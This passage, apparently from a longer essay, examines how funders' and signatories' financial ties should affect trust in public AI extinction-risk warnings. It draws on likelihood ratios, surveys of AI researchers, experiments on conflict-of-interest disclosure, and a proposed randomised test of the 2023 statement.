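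Suppose, for illustration, that a donor owns 1 per cent of a company worth $500 billion, and that a licensing law would raise the company's value by 5 per cent while a one-year pause would lower it by 15 per cent. The donor would gain $250 million from the law and lose $750 million from the pause. A warning would then increase the donor's expected wealth only if it raised the chance of a licensing law by more than three times as much as it raised the chance of a pause. Whether someone expects the donor to profit or lose from the warning therefore depends on whether they think a pause is politically impossible or quite likely.

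Karnofsky's questioners feared that Anthropic shares would make an influential person too soft on the industry. One of them guessed that he might be among the ten people in the world who would lose most from a pause in AI development, and asked what he was doing about it. He replied that he had said publicly that the world would pause if the decision were his. That answers the charge of hiding his view, but a person can favour a pause in principle and still spend his working life on standards that let the companies carry on.

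If donors' shares affect AI risk statements at all, the more plausible effect seems to be on which policies the statements recommend. An investor who is honestly afraid of AI doesn't need shares to motivate him to fund warnings, but the shares might make him prefer warnings that call for testing and licensing over ones that call for a halt. A researcher who hoped to renew her grant might notice which kind he paid for. Readers who discount a signatory's alarm because of a Coefficient Giving grant could therefore be correcting in the wrong direction.

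Shares can affect an investor's judgement whichever way he expects the price to move, so uncertainty about the direction doesn't remove the competing interest. But that interest belongs to whoever owns the shares, such as the donor or an engineer at Anthropic who signs a warning about AI. The engineer could gain or lose the price of a house, while a doctoral student on a Coefficient Giving fellowship has his rent paid until the fellowship ends, whatever happens to Anthropic's shares.

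## How far a disclosed tie should, and does, change readers' trust

If an organiser prints the student's fellowship and the engineer's shares beside their names, readers still have to decide how much less, or more, to trust each signature. Probability theory gives a rough guide to how much their trust should change. Experiments can test how much it does change, and the most useful ones come from medicine and from a laboratory game with jars of coins.

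### What one signature is worth

A signature is evidence for a claim if the person would be more likely to sign when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose an expert has a 30 per cent chance of signing a warning if the danger is real, and a 20 per cent chance if it is not, because some experts would worry anyway. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, or 1.5, so a reader who sees the signature should multiply her odds that the danger is real by 1.5.

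If ten such experts sign and each decided independently, she should multiply her odds by 1.5 ten times, or by about 58 in total. If three of them would always have signed or refused together, because all three take their view from the same funder, those three count as one signatory, which leaves eight and a factor of about 26. The table applies this to a reader who initially thought there was a 5 per cent chance that the danger was real.

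| Independent voices among ten signatures | Odds multiply by about | Reader moves from 5 per cent to about |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 75 per cent |
| 8 | 26 | 57 per cent |
| 1 | 1.5 | 7 per cent |

If three of the ten signatories share a funder, the reader should therefore trust the statement less, but she should not return to the view she held before reading it. She should return to that view, or close to it, only if a funder had determined what all ten thought.

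A grant can also make one person's signature weaker evidence without linking it to anyone else's. If wanting to please her funder raises a researcher's chance of signing from 30 to 60 per cent when the danger is real, and from 20 to 50 per cent when it is not, the ratio of the two chances falls from 1.5 to 1.2. Her signature is then weaker evidence than before, but it still supports the claim. It would count against the claim only in the strange case where the grant made her more likely to sign if the danger was imaginary than if it was real.

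Some signatures provide almost no evidence of danger, for reasons that a funding note wouldn't show. A man who has campaigned about AI for twenty years at his own expense would sign whether or not the danger was real, so his ratio is about 1. The signature of an engineer at an AI company may be stronger evidence than the average one if the warning could cost him money. If he had a 6 per cent chance of signing if the danger was real and a 2 per cent chance if it wasn't, his ratio is 3, and a note about his shares should make readers trust him more. But readers have to be sure whether the shares gave him a reason to sign or a reason not to, and for a company like Anthropic they often can't be.

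The same arithmetic applies to people who refused. An expert with a 30 per cent chance of signing if the danger is real has a 70 per cent chance of refusing, against 80 per cent if it isn't, so each refusal multiplies the odds by 0.875. If the organiser approached forty such experts and ten signed, the thirty refusals almost exactly cancel the ten signatures, and the reader should stay at about 5 per cent. Experts who never opened the email don't count as refusals. Organisers publish who signed but seldom how many people they asked, though they already have that number. It could change a reader's conclusion more than learning that three of the signatories had received a grant.

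### How many opinions a list contains

People with a common funder will rarely agree as completely as the three experts above. More often their opinions are somewhat alike, and a formula from survey sampling handles that case. Suppose *n* people each estimate something, every estimate has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between two people's errors is ρ. The variance of their average estimate is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. If *m* people with wholly independent errors did the same, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

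m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 signatories and a ρ of 0.1, the effective number is about nine. Adding names barely raises it, because it can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is ten. A list of 350 counts as 9.7 people and a list of 1,224 as 9.9.

In the formula, ρ measures shared mistakes, not agreement. If a hundred geologists agree on the age of a rock because each dated it carefully, their ρ may be close to zero. The formula is also meant for numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to signatures, which are yes or no.

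An example shows when disclosure would be useful. Suppose that 20 of 100 signatories share a funder, that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of 0.5, and that nobody else's errors are correlated. A reader who doesn't know which 20 they are has to weight everyone equally, and gets the equivalent of 34 independent opinions. If the organiser marks the 20, the reader can count them as roughly two people and the other 80 in full, which gives the equivalent of 82 independent opinions. Now suppose that all 100 have also read the same few books, so that any two signatories who don't share the funder have errors with a correlation of 0.1.

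| | Reader can't tell who shares the funder | Reader knows which 20 do |
|---|---|---|
| No other shared influence | 34 | 82 |
| Everyone has also read the same books | 8 | 9 |

In the second row, disclosure gains her only one opinion. Shared reading can make people's errors alike, as shared money does, but disclosure forms don't cover it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Coxon read at school, may well have influenced more of the 2023 signatories than any foundation did. Organisers could help readers account for this by asking each signatory when they first became worried and what persuaded them. Nobody seems to have measured ρ among AI researchers, so it isn't clear which row is closer to the truth.

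### Asking researchers who were not on the list

A survey avoids some of these difficulties because it counts both worried and unworried people, and its respondents aren't drawn from an organiser's contacts. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has carried out the best-known surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It asks people who have recently published at leading conferences, among other things, how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

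Surveys of AI researchers have produced fairly steady results. In the 2016 survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that machines better than people at every task would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction. AI Impacts surveyed 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38 and 51 per cent of the 2023 respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. About two thirds of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad one.

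AI Impacts published its latest survey results in September 2026, from answers collected in December 2024. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed answers from 1,580 people. On average, they put the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at 18.3 per cent, with a median of 10 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave one of at least 25 per cent.

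The median on the general question doubled from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent a year later, but this is a smaller change than it sounds. People tend to answer in round numbers, and only 51 per cent of respondents answered 10 or above. If a couple of people in every hundred had answered 5 instead of 10, the median could have fallen back to 5. The average is also a poor summary, because a minority with very high estimates raises it.

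These answers give the May 2023 statement some support that doesn't depend on whom the Center for AI Safety approached. Somebody who puts the chance of such a disaster at 10 per cent would presumably agree that preventing it should be a priority. However, it was not the researchers' main worry. Portfolio reported that 83 per cent thought AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals. On the pace of development, 34 per cent preferred it faster and 34 per cent slower.

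AI Impacts doesn't appear to have sorted the answers by who funds the respondents, which would show directly what researchers without EA money think. But in 2023 it asked a question that is nearly as useful, about how much respondents had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, reported that those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" gave the same 5 per cent median as everyone else. Respondents could also choose "I can't remember thinking about this", and researchers who chose that are unlikely to be funded to study the subject.

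The survey is the best available evidence that concern about extinction extends beyond people paid by EA funders. But its respondents said they had hardly considered the question. The researchers who know most about AI risk are often paid to study it, so a reader who accepts opinions only from people with no funding may have to settle for less informed ones.

In 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed interviews with volunteers who worked or had worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half, according to SMARTmania's Czech report on the series, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts and acknowledged that people from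 safety teams were overrepresented. A viewer of the twelve published interviews who did not know this could easily overestimate how worried the rest of the field is.

### Who paid for the survey, and who did not answer it

These surveys also have a tie to EA money, because Open Philanthropy has been one of AI Impacts' funders. In the FAQ, Grace addressed the suspicion that her team might shape the results to please its funders. She agreed that funding is a reasonable thing to worry about in general, but wrote that money for this kind of work had been easy to find, so there was little incentive to do anything dishonourable for it. Much of the money raised for the survey went to the respondents, about $50 each for some 2,000 people. The payments were meant to reduce bias from people not answering, and she thought it would be odd to spend $100,000 on that only to put the bias back. She did not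 name the funders in her answer.

Grace's argument is persuasive against the charge that her team rigged the questions. It is weaker against selection by funders, since a donor can influence public debate by choosing which questions somebody asks thousands of researchers. (If an EA funder's grant covered the $50 payments, about 2,000 AI researchers now have a direct tie to it, which is a good argument for a minimum sum on any disclosure form.)

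Asking researchers a different question can give a very different impression. Portfolio described another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. The two results are compatible, because someone may put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent when asked for a number and still worry more from day to day about deepfakes. This appears to be the study that Grace criticises in the FAQ for its response rate of 4 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for her own 2023 survey.

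Critics also object that asking AI researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* pointed to the headlines that followed the 2023 survey, which all said in some form that researchers gave AI a 5 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. But the question also covered a permanent and severe loss of human power in which people survive. Grace wrote in the FAQ that there was little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable. She still thought they were worth having, since many people had assumed that nobody working in AI was worried.

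The respondents' other forecasts are a reason for caution. In the December 2024 survey, they gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2098. A job is roughly a set of tasks, so the 56-year gap suggests that many of these numbers depend heavily on wording. The extinction estimates varied much less with wording in 2023, at 5 or 10 per cent. Even so, it is safer to read them as meaning that the risk is not negligible than as measurements of it.

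Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not take part, and their views are the largest unknown. The organisation had tried to avoid over-representing worried researchers by describing the subject in its 2023 invitation only as "the future of AI progress", and 95 per cent of those who answered one question finished the survey. Grace calculated that the 2023 medians would still have been 5 per cent if everyone who dropped out or skipped the question had been among the least concerned. None of this shows what people who never opened the email think. If 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, but only 30 per cent of non-respondents would have, the true figure for the field would be about 32 per cent, which is still a lot of researchers.

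Known gaps in participation push the results in different directions. In 2023 women took part at about two thirds of the usual rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with first degrees from Asia also answered less often, and they gave higher estimates of the danger. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the latest survey because those companies now publish less, and nobody knows whether their answers would have raised or lowered the figures.

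Other recent surveys suggest more disagreement about priorities than a list of signatures does. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants normally answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Each expert chose three areas of concern for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. Only 26.8 per cent chose the top risk, weapons and cyberattacks, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected for each risk if the experts had picked at random.

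The news outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation. According to the Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4 per cent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Nearly half expected AI's long-term effect to be good. With so few respondents, the margin of error is about ten points either way, even if Cybernews chose them at random.

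### What readers do with a funding note

The best-known experiment on funding disclosures, *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim and colleagues, 2012), concerns drug trials. The investigators wrote to 503 American specialists in internal medicine, and 269 replied. The physicians read abstracts of invented trials of three invented drugs. The investigators varied each trial's rigor and, separately, whether the abstract named the funder as a drug company, named it as the National Institutes of Health (the American government's main funder of medical research), or didn't name one.

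Naming a company as the funder made the physicians rate the same trial as less rigorous, feel less confident in its result and become less willing to prescribe the drug. The odds ratio for willingness to prescribe was 0.68 compared with no funding note, and 0.52 compared with the government funder. An odds ratio of 0.68 means that if half of the physicians would have prescribed a drug when the abstract gave no funder, about 40 per cent would have done so after reading that a company had paid.

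They responded more strongly to quality than to funding, with an odds ratio of about 3 for a highly rigorous trial compared with a moderately rigorous one. But they trusted company-funded trials less by about the same amount whether the methods were good or bad. This seems wrong, since a sponsor has less room to influence a large, well-blinded trial than a sloppy one. If readers of AI risk research behave the same way, a careful EA-funded experiment would lose as much credit as a careless one.

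In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found a less comfortable result. They asked students to guess how much money was in jars of coins that they saw briefly and from a distance. Other students, who could examine the jars more closely, advised them. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, while others earned more if it was high. Only some of the guessers whose advisers had a reason to exaggerate were told about it in a disclosure.

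| What the adviser's pay depended on | Average advice, about | Average guess, about |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16 | $14 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Guessers who knew of the conflict went about $6 below the advice, compared with about $3 for those who didn't. But the advisers had raised their advice by $4, so the guesses ended up higher and less accurate than without disclosure. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once the other person had been warned, and that some may also have raised their advice to offset the discount they expected.

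The second part of this result applies only loosely to signatories, because they can only decide whether to sign a sentence that somebody else wrote, and can't exaggerate it. The organiser does choose the words, and might feel entitled to stronger ones after publishing a full account of its donors. The experiment is most relevant to individuals who give interviews. In Palisade's series, when marketing came up, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious because an AI company pays her. Most people would find that disarming, but it is hard to guess whether they would then discount what she said by the right amount or trust her more for having admitted it.

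Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, drew on this work when considering whether AI conferences should require disclosure. They accepted that disclosing a conflict can increase trust when it should reduce it, but still thought researchers should not abandon transparency statements. Their figures suggest that readers of AI research have had little experience with such statements. Between 15 and 20 per cent of the purely academic papers they examined acknowledged a company, but only three of more than 10,000 papers contained an explicit statement about conflicts of interest.

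Expert readers may also ignore disclosures. *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review* (John, Loewenstein, Marder and Callaham, 2019) describes a trial at an emergency medicine journal in which a random half of the reviewers saw the authors' disclosures. Over about 3,000 reviews, the two groups gave papers almost identical marks, about 2.7 out of 5.

The reviewers may have ignored the disclosures because they had the whole paper, including its methods and data. Kesselheim's physicians had an abstract, and the students had only a glimpse of a jar and what someone told them. If readers rely more on a funding note when they have less other information, disclosure could have a large effect on how they judge a one-sentence statement.

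None of these experiments involved a charity. Disclosing a grant from a philanthropic foundation could raise trust among readers who have never heard of Coefficient Giving, since the foundation may sound to them more like the National Institutes of Health than like a drug company, but it would probably lower trust among those who have read about a billionaire-backed network in Washington. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 don't seem to have settled whether disclosing charitable funding raises or lowers trust, either in general or for experts who warn about AI.

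### A randomised test of the 2023 statement

Testing this on the Center for AI Safety's statement would be quite simple. Investigators would randomly assign members of the public to four groups and ask them all how likely AI is to cause human extinction and how high a priority preventing it should be. One group would answer without seeing the statement. Another would first read it with the names, posts and employers of the first fifty signatories. A third would read the same page plus a line stating that Open Philanthropy had given the organiser $5.2 million some months earlier. The fourth would get that line and another stating that twenty of the fifty worked at companies that build AI. All of this information is true, so the investigators would not have to deceive the participants.

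The group that never sees the statement is essential, because it shows whether readers discount the signatures or turn against the claim. Suppose people who haven't read the statement put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent on average, and those who have read it with the names but without the funding line put it at 18. If the group that also saw the funding line answered 15, the line would have reduced the statement's influence, which is the kind of adjustment the likelihood ratios support. An answer of 7 would mean that readers had mistakenly treated the grant as evidence that the danger was unreal, and organisers who fear hostile use of their disclosures would have good reason to worry. An answer of 20 would mean that the line had made the statement more persuasive.

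The investigators would need about 565 people in each of the four groups, or 2,260 altogether, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 5 points. To detect a difference of 2 points, they would need about 3,500 in each group. Both figures assume that people's answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, which is plausible for a question that some will answer with 0 and others with 90. The investigators should also publish their planned analysis in advance, since a study with several questions and four groups gives many chances to find a difference by luck.

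A second round could vary how the disclosure line describes the funder. It could accurately call Open Philanthropy a charitable foundation for some readers, a foundation linked to effective altruism for others, and a foundation financed by a co-founder of Facebook for the rest. If readers' answers differed greatly, organisers and critics would both have an incentive to argue over the wording, which would strengthen the case for a standard form that gives only the funder's name.

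The effect of disclosing the organiser's grant is easier to test than the effect of disclosing the signatories' own grants, because nobody has traced enough of the signatories' grants to describe them accurately. To test the signatories' grants, the investigators could write a new statement with invented signatories and vary how many of them held grants from the same foundation. They could then compare readers' answers with the effective-number formula and see whether readers react more strongly to three grants from one donor than to three grants from three donors. Readers should, but quite possibly they would just count the grants.

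Members of the public are also not the readers organisers most want to reach. Congressional staff would be a better sample, though there are fewer of them and they are much harder to recruit. Coefficient Giving and AI companies should probably not fund the test, and the investigators would have to name the funder in the paper, whoever it is.
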